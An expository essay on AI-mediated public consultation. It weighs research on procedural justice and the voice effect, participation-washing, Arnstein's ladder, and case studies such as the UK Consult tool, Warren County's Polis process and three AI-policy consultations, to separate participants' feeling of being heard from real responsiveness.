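# AI-Run Public Consultation: Perceived Legitimacy and Real Responsiveness

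## What AI-mediated consultation is and what it can change

In a public consultation, a government, agency, council or company asks people for their views on a proposal before it decides what to do. The UK has about 500 a year, on subjects from the licensing of cosmetic procedures to the future of the water industry, according to a government web page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The organisation that asks for views and then decides is the *consulting body*. A consultation is *AI-mediated* if an AI system questions the participants, summarises what they say, or drafts the replies they receive.

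The most obvious reason to consult people is to learn from them. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes what can happen when a government doesn't. In 2014 the UK Ministry of Justice launched a reform that handed much of the probation service to 21 private companies, paid by results, despite objections from probation staff. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive and can't be attributed to a single provider, so nobody could properly measure the results the companies were paid for. Gilbert argues that anyone working in the field could have explained this. Ending the contracts early cost taxpayers £467 million.

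Some bodies also consult because the law requires it, and many hope that people will accept a decision more readily if they had a part in it. For example, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a policy brief from a German foundation, refers to strengthening citizens' "sense of agency and belonging". A consultation can achieve some of these aims without the others, as when participants are content but the consulting body has learned nothing.

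### The five stages

The stages of a consultation are inviting people, questioning them, summarising what they say, deciding and replying. AI tools now exist for every stage, but some stages have more than others. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* sorts 50 cases from 22 countries into nine types of tool. Bertelsmann Stiftung counts 15 of the 50 as tools for making sense of what people wrote or said, more than any other type.

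**Invitation.** The consulting body chooses whom to ask and tells them what it proposes. AI tools translate the material or simplify it; Swindon Borough Council in England built one that turns official documents into an easy-read format for people with learning disabilities. However, better documents do not ensure a representative turnout, and no later stage can correct an unrepresentative one. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) points out that using software to analyse responses more accurately does not make the respondents more representative.

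Public consultations traditionally question people through a form or a public meeting. An AI interviewer can instead ask each person follow-up questions, and an AI facilitator can chair a discussion. In Chile in 2021, an AI facilitator divided speaking time among 514 people who deliberated for three days. With Dembrane, a Dutch product, participants record small-group conversations on their own phones. The software transcribes them and identifies themes while everyone is still in the room, so participants can check and dispute the results. On Polis, an open-source platform, people post short statements and vote on one another's instead of holding a conversation.

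**Summary.** Someone has to summarise thousands of consultation answers for decision-makers. The UK government's Consult tool uses a language model to find themes in written answers and match each answer to them. DSIT, the science and technology department that built it, states that no citizen interacts with Consult, that it makes no policy decisions and that officials review its output. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The UK government's *Consult* (2026) reports that departments were still joining a waitlist in July 2026, with a full rollout planned for 2027. Local governments have moved faster. Go Vocal, a company that sells consultation platforms,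 says that more than 240 of them have used its analysis feature, and MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a pilot in which English planning authorities tried a similar tool.

**Decision.** People still do the work at this stage. AI can simulate the effects of an option, but it influences decisions mainly indirectly, through the summary that reaches the committee. According to the OECD, the impact of participation often suffers because nothing connects it to policymaking, and AI tools cannot fix that. For the same reason, one of the standards that Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* sets for AI-assisted listening is a clear connection between what an institution hears and what it decides.

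**Reply.** The consulting body tells people what it decided and, ideally, why. Generative AI can draft the reply and adapt it for different audiences.

Warren County, Kentucky, took an AI-mediated consultation from public input to a strategic plan. According to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents’ ideas*, nearly 8,000 people used Polis between 14 February and 17 March 2025 to say what they wanted from the next 25 years. They posted 3,940 ideas and cast more than a million votes. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, then grouped the ideas into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics. Most of the steps between a resident's vote and the plan came after the AI had finished. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes how volunteers in eight working groups read the public feedback alongside their own ideas and wrote recommendations. A local consultancy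 combined these, and the county's governing body received a plan with nine priorities in April 2026.

### Being heard and making a difference

Four terms are needed to describe what a consultation achieves.

- *Perceived legitimacy* is how far people believe that a decision was properly made and deserves acceptance.
- *Felt voice* is a participant's sense of having been heard.
- *Felt influence* is a participant's belief that their input affected the decision.
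- *Responsiveness* is how far the decision would have differed had the public input been different.

A survey can measure the first three because they are beliefs and feelings. Responsiveness is a fact about the decision, and it is hard to measure because it depends on what the same body would have decided after hearing something else. Participants who are asked about it can only guess.

People can feel that they were heard (felt voice) without feeling that they affected the decision (felt influence), and vice versa. Someone might complain, for example, "They listened carefully and then did what they were always going to do." That person may still think the process was fair, since people tend to judge a procedure fairer when they can state their views (the *voice effect*).

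Felt influence and responsiveness can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. All of them turn up in ordinary life.

| | High responsiveness | Low responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| **High felt influence** | A school asks parents whether to hold parents' evening on Tuesday or Thursday. Most say Thursday, the school books Thursday, and the parents know why. | An office manager asks the staff which coffee machine to buy, having ordered one the week before. Most happen to name that model and believe they chose it. |
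| **Low felt influence** | A library stays open an extra hour on Saturdays because of its comment cards, but never says so. The people who filled in the cards assume that nobody read them. | A firm surveys its staff about a parking charge after announcing the start date. Nobody thinks the answers will matter, and they don't. |

The parking survey wastes time but fools nobody. The coffee machine case is the troubling one because everyone involved is happy. A satisfaction survey in that office would produce excellent scores, so the manager would have no reason to do anything differently next time.

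AI could correct or create false beliefs about whether comments affected a decision. It could write to each library user and truthfully explain which comments led to the extra hour. It could also write an equally warm letter about how much the comments had helped when nobody was ever going to change the decision. Both uses would need much the same software and cost about the same.

### When a body is right to keep its plan

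A consulting body can be responsive and still have good reasons to reject what most respondents ask for. The money may not exist, the law may forbid it, or the respondents may be a small and untypical part of the people affected. UK courts apply the Gunning principles, a test named after a 1985 case and summarised in the Consultation Institute's *New Survey Exposes the UK’s Consultation Gap*. The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give its reasons, allow adequate time for answers and conscientiously take those answers into account before deciding, but it does not have to do what respondents ask. The institute advises public bodies to show how responses "altered or confirmed" the decision, so a consultation can legitimately leave the decision unchanged.

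Sometimes many of the responses to a consultation are not genuine. The UK health department received almost 120,000 responses to its 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping. It classified 77% of them as the work of bots, nearly all opposing restrictions on vapes, and left them out of its analysis (Bowthorpe, 2026, *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*). Of the valid responses, 79.6% supported the plans for disposable vapes (press coverage quoted in Black, 2026, *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*). The department kept to its plan, which most of the genuine respondents supported, although a raw count would have shown heavy opposition.

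Even so, the vaping case does not show that the department was responsive. To show that, we would need to know what it would have done if 79.6% of real people had objected. A department might leave its plan unchanged whether or not it paid attention to the responses. A changed plan is not proof of responsiveness either, since a council may drop a scheme after a hostile consultation because a grant fell through that same week.

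Counting how many people take each side measures only part of a body's responsiveness, because the content of their submissions also matters. A body that would ignore another thousand copies of the same form letter, but would reconsider if one letter exposed a mistake in its costings, is responsive in a way that most people would want. Consultation Guru notes that experienced consultors have often found a single stakeholder's insight enough to swing an argument.

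### What people expect from consultations

Most people do not expect a consultation to change much. The best figures come from the OECD's 2025 survey on trust in public institutions, which covered 33 member countries and five candidate countries and was published in June 2026. The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) reports that only 32% of people across the member countries think their government would be likely to adopt the opinions expressed in a public consultation. Slightly more, 39%, think that taking part in a consultation has moderate or significant influence on what government does, compared with 68% for voting. The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) reports that 39% think a national policy would probably change if more than half the population spoke out against it,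 while 41% think that unlikely.

These answers reflect the reputation of consultations more than experience of them, since only 8% of respondents had taken part in one in the previous year. The survey did not measure what governments did with the input they received, so the figures cannot show whether the pessimists are right.

The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) reports that 69% of people who feel that the political system gives people like them a say trust their national government, compared with 22% of those who feel they have no say. This gap of 47 percentage points is much larger than the gaps linked to money worries (18 points) or education (14 points). Only 31% of people feel they have a say.

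The link between feeling that one has a say and trusting the government is a correlation, and the causes could run several ways. People who already trust a government may therefore assume that it listens to them. Party loyalty also plays a part. Among people who backed a governing party, 38% feel they have a say, compared with 25% of those who did not, and the first group is also far more trusting. The OECD says that political voice remains one of the strongest correlates of trust after controlling for education and other views of government. This makes it harder to dismiss the link as a side effect of schooling, but such controls cannot show whether trust or the feeling of having a say comes first.

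The 47-point gap is still very tempting to an institution worried about trust. It suggests that trust will rise if more people *feel* they have a say, and that feeling is easier to produce than an actual say. The survey also found that people who complain that elected officials do not care what they want are 16 points less likely to trust the government, whereas the gap is only 3 points for people who complain of too few chances to talk to officials. An institution looking for the easiest remedy could conclude that seeming to care would raise trust more than opening another channel.

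The OECD warns that tokenistic exercises can undermine trust, and it asks governments to explain why when they do not use what people told them. But its first piece of advice is to focus on "helping more people feel like they have a say", and an official reading quickly could take that to mean making people feel heard without giving them more influence.

Something close to this already happens when organisations report success. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* lists among the project's results that 83% of the residents surveyed believe the AI-generated report will lead to a better plan. They were judging a plan that nobody had yet written. A more useful lead on the same page is the county chief executive's statement that residents' support for redeveloping the riverfront led the county to approach the federal government about funding. The riverfront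 does appear in the 2026 plan, but one would need to find out whether the volunteers would have included it anyway. None of this means that Google or the county built the system to produce agreeable survey answers, and nobody has shown that any deployed consultation system was trained on participants' sense of legitimacy.

### An invented example: the evening buses

Later sections return to the following invented case. A city plans to end evening buses on six routes to save money. It invites residents to comment, and 4,000 do so through an AI interviewer, which asks what they use the buses for and follows up on their answers. Most object, some because they work late shifts or visit relatives, and others because they dislike the idea of a city that shuts down at seven. An AI tool sorts the interviews into themes for the council, the council votes, and another tool drafts a reply to each resident.

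Suppose the council ends all six services. It may have read the summary closely and looked for the money elsewhere without finding it, or it may have signed the new contract with the bus company before the first interview. In either case, a resident could receive the same courteous letter thanking her for mentioning her late shift. If the council instead keeps two of the routes, the objections may have saved them, or the council may have listed six so that it could later give two back. To distinguish these possibilities, one has to ask what the council would have done if the 4,000 residents had said something else.

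## Why having a say makes a decision feel fair

A resident who objects to the bus cuts can see how the council treated her but not what it would have done without her. People rely heavily on how they were treated when they judge whether a decision was fair. The study of such judgements, *procedural justice*, began in the 1970s with the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews the three decades of research that followed.

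### Control over the argument and control over the result

Thibaut and Walker distinguished two kinds of control that a person in a dispute may have. *Process control* is influence over the evidence and arguments that reach the decision-maker, and *decision control* is the power to shape the result directly. People haggling over a used car have both. In mediation, the parties let a third party run some of the discussion but keep decision control, because nobody can force a deal on them. In a trial with a lawyer on each side, the parties give up decision control to a judge or jury but keep process control, because each side chooses what to argue. The parties have neither kind of control when an investigating judge gathers the evidence and also gives the verdict.

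A public consultation resembles a trial in that residents argue and the council decides. But residents have less process control than litigants do, because the council picks the questions and an official or an AI tool summarizes the answers before any councillor reads them.

Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine conflicts and say which procedure would settle them most fairly. A strong majority chose the one with an advocate for each side, even though the descriptions left out words such as "lawyer" and "judge". MacCoun reports that later studies found the same preference in European countries whose courts rely on investigating judges. People who had to leave the decision to someone else still wanted to present their case. Thibaut and Walker were the first to document this voice effect systematically.

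The desire to have a say can be strong enough to upset a government's plans. In the 1980s New Jersey sent car-accident lawsuits worth up to $15,000 to a short arbitration hearing, and either side could reject the result. Officials expected to save court time, but the cases took longer. Many people who would otherwise have settled privately chose the hearing, and the share of private settlements fell from 92% to 45%. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side as more important than winning or keeping costs down.

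The voice effect is stronger among people who dislike large gaps in power, an attitude more common in the US and Germany than in China or Mexico. MacCoun reports that Brockner and Wiesenfeld's 1996 review of 45 studies found that fair procedure typically matters more to people when they are unhappy with the outcome. A council therefore has most to gain from a good hearing when its decision will disappoint the people who attend.

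### Comments on a decision that was already final

*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) tested whether people value a say that cannot change anything. In the study, 179 students did a simulated job in which an experimenter set each student's work goal. He gave some students a goal with no chance to comment. He told others their goal and said it was final before hearing their views, then repeated the same goal in "a calm and reassuring tone". He told the rest that a goal of 12 was tentative, asked for their views and lowered it to 10.

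| | Fairness of the procedure (out of 5) | Perceived control |
|---|---|---|
| No voice | 2.43 | 1.68 |
| Voice after a final decision | 3.15 | 2.52 |
| Voice before the decision | 3.70 | 3.26 |

Commenting on a final decision raised the fairness rating by 0.72 points. The researchers attributed this to the symbolic part of the voice effect, because the comments could not change the decision. Commenting before the decision added another 0.55 points, which they attributed to the instrumental part, the value of having a say as a way to influence the outcome.

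The ratings of control complicate this division. Students who knew that the goal was final had no more control than students who said nothing, yet they felt they had much more. Some of the 0.72 points could therefore come from a mistaken belief in their own influence. The researchers checked this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of voice's effect on fairness comes through perceived control. Perceived control accounted for some of the gain in fairness but not all. People apparently value having a say for its own sake, and they also tend to imagine that it had an effect.

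Responsiveness in the middle group was zero by design, yet the students' sense of influence rose, even though the experimenter had told them the truth. MacCoun notes that the researchers expected a stronger effect where "a decision maker actively hides the ineffectiveness of input", and thought such cases might well be more common in real life than those where the decision maker is open about it.

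The numbers will not carry over to a city council. The participants were male undergraduates, and a heavier workload in a laboratory is a milder loss than losing the last bus home. In the most favourable condition, participants had a chance to influence the goal and also received a visibly easier one, so some of the 0.55 points may come from pleasure at having less to do.

### Why people value a say

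Thibaut and Walker themselves gave an instrumental explanation, that people want process control because it improves their chances of a good result. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, noticed that nobody had directly tested the first step of this argument, that having a say makes people expect a better result.

In one experiment, researchers asked 129 students to list unusual uses for a cardboard box and told them that the more creative half would win $5. Some students could then write to the judge explaining why their ideas were better than other people's. The others were told that they would skip this usual step, and they wrote about their hometowns instead. Exactly half would win, so giving everyone a say could not improve everyone's chances. Yet students who had argued their case rated their chances higher than the others did (0.21 against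 −0.30 on a standardised scale). They also rated the procedure fairer (6.88 against 6.48 out of 8).

Having a say made people more optimistic about winning and made them feel more fairly treated, but on this evidence the optimism was not the reason they felt that way. Students who expected to win were hardly more likely than the rest to think the procedure fair. Hildreth and colleagues write in their abstract that higher expectations account for part of the gain in fairness, but they found no such contribution in their own tests, either in this experiment or in a second one with 355 people.

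The main rival to the instrumental account is the *group-value* theory of Allan Lind and Tom Tyler. They argue that people judge their standing in a group by how its authorities treat them, so a neutral, trustworthy and polite hearing makes them feel that they belong and that their views count. In their second experiment, Hildreth and colleagues therefore asked participants how valued and respected they felt. Feeling respected helped explain why people with a say gave higher fairness ratings than people who were openly refused one, but not why they gave higher ratings than people who never heard that a say was possible. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because participants answered the questions about respect and fairness in one sitting, and someone who simply liked the session could have given high ratings throughout.

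A survey of union members described by MacCoun gives better support for the group-value theory. Fair procedure generally made members more willing to accept a supervisor's decision, but those who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and only weakly with American society were exceptions. If the same holds for a consultation, a courteous interview will do least to win acceptance from residents who already feel they don't belong in the city. Experiments on AI and feeling heard have begun to test whether an AI interviewer can convey respect at all.

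According to *fairness heuristic theory*, which Lind developed with Kees van den Bos, people often have to leave decisions to an authority without knowing whether they can trust it, so they rely on what they do know. They take a fair hearing as evidence of good intentions. In laboratory experiments, having a say mattered less once people knew whether the authority was trustworthy or what other people had received, though it rarely stopped mattering altogether.

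The theory fits public consultations uncomfortably well. The bus passenger does not know whether the council was open to persuasion, so has to judge by the interviewer's manner instead. The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to let residents look up what the council did after its last ten consultations. The interviewer's manner should then influence them less.

In *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers*, Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska used money to measure the effect of having a say. In groups of three, two people earned a joint sum of 2,000 units by counting zeros on a screen, and one did three times as much of the work as the other. The third person, who received a fixed payment, divided the sum between them. Before the division, some of the harder workers could tell this decision-maker what split they considered fair. After the division, each harder worker unexpectedly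 received another 1,000 units and could give some to the decision-maker. They did not yet know how the sum had been divided, so they stated how much they would give for each possible split.

Workers who had no say gave 103 units on average, while those who had stated what split they considered fair gave 210. Those who could also write a message of up to 800 characters gave 181, so the chance to write more did not increase giving. Workers who had a say gave more for almost every split, including many that left them with less than half. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance only for extreme splits. An exploratory analysis found the effect almost entirely among women, a pattern that some other studies of fair procedure confirm and others do not.

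Workers who had a say rated their influence at about 5 out of 10, against 1.9 for those without one, but they did not expect a larger share. This differs from what Hildreth and colleagues found, perhaps because their students were arguing that they deserved to win, whereas these workers were only saying what would be fair. Workers with a say also ended up with less, about 1,880 units from the division and the gift stage compared with 2,144 for the others, because the decision-makers awarded them less and they gave more of it away. They still rated the outcome as fairer than the others did.

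### Asking Vietnamese firms about a safety rule

Experiments in which students divide small sums are very different from government decision-making. Malesky and Taussig, in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, tested the voice effect on 1,200 firms in and around Hanoi that were about to face a new regulation on hazardous chemicals. Vietnam's labour ministry estimated that fewer than 10% of firms complied with rules on worker safety, according to J-PAL's *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, a summary from a research network that helped fund the trial.

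Interviewers from a business association with close ties to the state visited every firm in late 2014 and early 2015. They showed 388 control firms a video about the association's work. Another 295 firms received the draft regulation and watched a video about its 11 most demanding clauses. The remaining 517 received the same materials, and the interviewers then asked them what each clause would cost and how the ministry could improve it. About a year later, chemical safety experts who knew nothing about the experiment's design visited the firms and asked to inspect their factories. By then about 30% of each group had dropped out, leaving 830 firms.

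| | Invited to comment | Information only | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the draft, a year later | 58% | 45% | 20% |
| Let the auditors in | 66% | 58% | 60% |
| Average compliance with the clauses that applied (refusal counts as zero) | 40% | 35% | 36% |

Asking about the government's legitimacy is delicate in a one-party state, so the interviewers asked whether officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them. Agreement rose from 49.8% to 73.4% among the firms invited to comment and from 52.4% to 69.2% among those that were not, which had also received friendly visits from the same association. The invitation therefore accounts for about 7 percentage points of the increase, and part of that reflects the invited firms' lower starting point.

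Letting an inspector in is stronger evidence than a survey answer, though Malesky and Taussig had not registered it as an outcome in advance. After adjusting for size, sector and location, they estimate that the invitation raised the share of firms granting access by 9.3 percentage points. Because of how they coded the groups, this is a gain over the firms that received only information, although they describe it as a gain over the control firms. The unadjusted gap between invited and control firms is 6 points, which could be due to chance.

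The compliance result depends on the access result. Malesky and Taussig counted any firm that didn't let auditors in as complying with nothing, because they assumed it probably had something to hide. Dividing each group's average compliance by the share of its firms that let auditors in gives about 60% in all three groups, so among the factories the auditors saw, the invited firms were no safer than the rest. When the researchers tested their assumption, the reported gain of 5.5 points stayed statistically significant if the unaudited factories complied with up to 32% of the clauses, and disappeared at about 60%. In districts where nearly every firm let auditors in, they estimated a similar gain, but from too few firms to rule out chance. The trial gives fair evidence that an invitation to comment makes firms more cooperative, but weaker evidence that workers ended up safer.

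The comments did change the regulation a little. The ministry revised eight of the 11 clauses, and firms' comments contributed directly to three of those revisions. Officials clarified the rules on washing facilities, allowed protective shields between chemicals and flames, and explained what they meant by an "operator position". A fourth change could be mistaken for a response to a comment. The ministry cut the minimum distance between welding and a chemical store from 20 metres to 15, and a firm had asked for a shorter distance where a wall stood in between. But the committee made the cut for its own reasons and did not require a wall.

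Most of the invited firms (72%) offered no comment specific enough to use, so they could not have influenced anything. When the researchers excluded the firms that had made useful comments, along with similar firms in the other groups, the estimated effect of the invitation grew. This suggests that the invitation itself led to the improvement, although J-PAL credits it to firms that "actively participate" in making the law.

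Malesky and Taussig conclude that firms responded to the chance to comment rather than to any change in the text. They concede that firms may have believed they had influence, and the trial cannot separate the effect of that belief from the effect of feeling respected. They also wonder how long the goodwill would last if firms came to see the consultation as being only for show, since people can react worse to having their input ignored than to not being consulted (the *frustration effect*).

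### The charge of false consciousness

If having a say produces goodwill even when it changes nothing, an authority can use it to keep people quiet. Cohen raised this concern in 1985 about companies that consult their staff. Cohen argued that employers and employees have conflicting interests, and that employers may use limited participation to win loyalty while keeping control. Critics borrowed the Marxist term *false consciousness* to describe people who accept an unfair arrangement because they misunderstand how it works. In 1993 Fox accused psychologists of making matters worse by assuming that authorities should have more legitimacy so that people would obey them more readily.

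MacCoun takes the charge seriously and gives an example that a colleague witnessed. The lawyers in a lawsuit had agreed on a settlement with the judge, but the plaintiff's lawyer warned that his client might hold out for a proper hearing. So the judge put on a robe, staged a hearing in an otherwise empty courtroom, and had the plaintiff testify from the witness chair. After telling her story, she accepted the settlement.

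Saying that the judge tricked her would imply that she misunderstood her own life, and scholars are wary of telling ordinary people that. A weaker criticism can rest on two questions of fact, whether her testimony could still have changed the settlement and whether she believed it could. MacCoun proposes comparing beliefs with facts in this way, which requires no view about what she ought to have wanted.

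One reply to the critics is that being heard has value in itself, as a form of respect. The woman wanted to tell her story to a judge, and she did. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's results lend this some support, since their students rated a hearing as fairer than no hearing even when they were told it could not change the goal. Respect is also a good reason for a council to listen to residents after signing the bus contract, provided that it tells them about the contract first. If it hides the contract and lets people plead for a service it has already cancelled, it is not treating them with respect. An honest council would still keep some of the goodwill. In the experiment, the hearing that students knew could not change the goal produced more than half of the total gain in fairness (0.72 of 1.27 points). Even honesty may leave a false impression, though, since the students felt some control after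 being told that they had none.

The other reply is about politics. Any decision leaves some people worse off, and a democracy cannot last unless most of them accept its decisions. On this view, a feeling of fairness is a public good, however it comes about. In *Procedure*, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, including Thibaut and Walker, held that a democracy cannot identify acceptable procedures without considering how participants see them. Sevier (2019), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes a more recent school of legal scholars who want people to obey the law because they believe legal institutions share their values, not because they fear punishment.

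The evidence for this second reply is weaker than its confident tone suggests. In a California survey that MacCoun reviews, people who trusted the authorities and felt fairly treated were much more likely to accept a decision, but only slightly more likely to comply with it. The standardised coefficients, which measure the strength of each link after allowing for other factors, were 0.46 and 0.32 for acceptance and 0.12 and 0.06 for compliance. Fair procedure also matters less when a decision offends people's deepest moral beliefs, and those decisions are the most likely to divide a country.

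Malesky and Taussig found this kind of acceptance in a one-party state, so it does not depend on democracy. They also cite work arguing that consultation helps authoritarian governments survive. Losing an election is easier to accept because the losers may win the next one, but residents have no such prospect if their council listens politely and never changes its mind.

Acceptance can still do good. If Vietnamese firms do follow a chemical safety rule because someone asked for their opinion, their workers benefit, whatever the firms believe about their influence. But asking for opinions would increase compliance with a bad rule just as much. If ending the evening buses is a mistake, the council will probably find out from angry residents, and residents who feel they had a fair hearing are less likely to be angry.

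## Consultation without influence, and whether people notice

A council that has already signed the bus contract still has a reason to consult residents, because people who have had a hearing may accept the cuts more quietly. An insurance executive with a similar aim once asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings between customers and claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims. Critics call it *participation-washing* when an organisation presents a process as participatory but gives participants little or no power over the result.

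### Degrees of power

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sets out the best-known scale of participation, which ranks eight kinds by how much power they give people over the result. Arnstein was a former adviser to Model Cities, a US government programme for poor neighbourhoods.

| Rung | What residents can do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme themselves | Citizen power |
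| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the seats on the body that decides | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate and strike bargains with officials | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Advise, or sit on a board where others can outvote them | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Answer surveys and speak at meetings | Tokenism |
| 3. Informing | Listen to officials | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Attend sessions meant to correct their attitudes | Non-participation |
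| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to an advisory committee | Non-participation |

Arnstein accepted that consulting people can be a legitimate step towards giving them power, but she considered consultation alone a sham because nothing assures people that officials will take their views into account. A council that asks residents for their views and then makes the decision itself is on the fourth rung of her ladder, whatever software it uses. An AI interviewer may ask better questions than a paper form, but it gives residents no more power.

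Arnstein's ladder ranks formal power, not responsiveness. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. Planners and residents then agreed to create credit institutions instead of an education programme. Arnstein classifies this case as consultation, the fourth rung, so by her own account people on that rung can change a plan.

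### How participation-washing works

The simplest way to consult people without giving them influence is to ask them too late. At a large and mostly hostile meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, residents demanded to know why they had played no part in drafting a grant proposal. The official in charge replied that they would be deeply involved once the money arrived, and that the meeting itself was an example of participation. To prove it, he called for a show of hands on each part of the plan, with questions such as who favoured a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

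Late consultation is also common in the design of AI systems. *From inclusion to illusion*, by Corsi, Melis and colleagues, reports that public involvement is mostly consultative. It cites an analysis based on Arnstein's ladder, which found that this involvement often only legitimises decisions already made.

Another method is to ask only about small things. Survey after survey in the 1960s "documented" that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds for young children. Arnstein points out that most of these women didn't know what else was on offer and assumed that a modest request was most likely to succeed. If they had known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. In the bus example, the council could instruct its AI interviewer to ask which of the six routes should close first. Even if the interviewer followed up on every answer, the interviews might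 never record that residents wanted to keep all six.

Organisers can also choose who speaks. Arnstein describes officials who put a few hand-picked "worthy" poor people on a public board. These appointees answered to no constituency, and the established members could outvote them. Some mayors boasted in private that they hired militant black leaders to silence them and destroy their credibility.

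When a consultation produces proposals, the organisers can adopt only the convenient ones. The French government rejected 53% of the recommendations from the Citizens' Convention for Climate, a panel of randomly selected citizens, and watered down or otherwise modified another 37%, according to figures cited in *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022). A government in this position can truthfully list the proposals it adopted, even if it would have carried them all out without the consultation.

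It is easier still to announce that "we listened" without naming any change. Organisers can support the claim with attendance figures, and Arnstein complained that officials measured participation by how many people came to meetings, took brochures home or answered a questionnaire. More than fifty years later, van Geuns (2025), in *Beyond the Façade*, makes the same complaint about AI governance, where organisers count the stakeholders they consulted but not the effects of what those people said. His essay is a polemic without data. He proposes giving affected people a veto over AI systems, which would move them to the top of Arnstein's ladder. But checking whether comments had an effect doesn't require first settling how much power the public should have.

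None of these methods requires a plan to deceive. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, note that some cities have begun to require participation workshops before they approve a building project. Developers hold the workshops because they need the permit, and the experts may ignore what people say. Experts also often don't know how to run a participatory process or whom to invite.

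Sloane and colleagues distinguish three forms of participation in AI development, each of which can go wrong in its own way:

- *Participation as work* is the labour that goes into training and improving AI systems, such as labelling photographs or solving the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots. People often do it without consent, credit or pay.
- *Participation as consultation* is a short project in which designers ask people for their views. The designers make no lasting commitment to the people they ask and may ignore what they hear.
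- *Participation as justice* is a long partnership for mutual benefit. A company can borrow the language of such partnerships without entering into one.

A single consultation can involve more than one of these. If the city's supplier used the bus interviews to improve its interviewing software, the residents would have been working for the supplier while the council consulted them.

### Three consultations about AI policy

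Governments have also asked the public how to govern AI itself. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined three such consultations. The US agency NTIA asked for comments on AI models that anyone can download and modify, Colombia's science ministry on a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically, and Australia's industry department on a discussion paper about responsible AI.

| | Submissions | Open for comment | What the government then published about the comments |
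|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 510 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | A response linking concerns to planned actions |
| United States | 326 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | A report noting that the agency had asked for comments |
| Colombia | 73 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | A final roadmap stating that comments had improved it |

Aaronson and Moreno looked for influence by checking whether each government had provided evidence that it used the comments. They went through speeches, reports and final policies, and wrote to the Colombian ministry. They then placed each country on a scale from informing the public to letting it decide. They adapted the scale from one by IAP2, an association of public participation professionals, adding steps for acknowledging and responding to comments. They concluded that all three governments had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none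 had been responsive.

In the American case, the NTIA did little more than say it had listened. Its head, Alan Davidson, said in a speech that the agency had "listened to concerns", but did not say what they were. According to the dates Aaronson and Moreno give, he spoke on 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period closed. The agency's July report did not show how any comment had influenced it. The NTIA had asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few.

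Colombia's ministry released its draft roadmap two days before it opened the consultation and did not attach it to the call for comments. One respondent complained that it was hard to find. More than half of the 73 respondents were academics. The final roadmap appeared on 12 February, six days after the consultation closed. It had the same structure and content as the draft and did not indicate what had changed. When Aaronson and Moreno asked, the ministry replied that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones. It listed the parts of the roadmap that the consultation was meant to enrich but did not identify any specific change.

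Six days is enough to read 73 forms, so the speed alone doesn't show that nobody read them. But six days is very little time to rewrite a national policy and get it approved. The ministry had also consulted academics and business leaders before it published the draft, so it may have considered the important choices already settled.

Australia did much better. Besides taking written submissions, the department held a series of round tables and a virtual town hall with 345 participants. Its interim response, published five months after the consultation closed, referred to suggestions from particular submissions, including one from the software company Salesforce and one from an anonymous individual. The department also set up a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards, after submissions called for specialised oversight. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments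 "really took the comments they received and changed policies". That seems harsh on Australia, although the department might have appointed the expert group even without those submissions.

The study is better evidence about disclosure than about influence, because a ministry that corrected its draft after reading a good comment, without saying so, would get the same mark as one that read nothing. But the public sees no more than Aaronson and Moreno did. A Colombian who sent in a form on 5 February and read the final roadmap a week later could not tell whether the form had made a difference.

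### The frustration effect

People often can't tell whether anyone used their input, but they may mind when they find out that nobody did. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Folger and three colleagues published a study of how people who have had a say react to an unfair result. Later researchers cite it for the frustration effect, in which being ignored can feel worse than not being asked. They explain that the invitation to speak raises people's hopes. The students in Hildreth and colleagues' study rated their chances of winning higher after arguing their case, so losing could have disappointed them more.

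Folger later developed a theory of resentment. As MacCoun summarises it, people are most discontented when they can easily imagine a better outcome and the decision-maker has given little justification for the one they got. People also judge a result partly by how others judge it. A resident who loses her evening bus is therefore most likely to feel frustrated if the council seemed open to persuasion, gave no good reason for its decision, and passed over a workable alternative that her neighbours supported.

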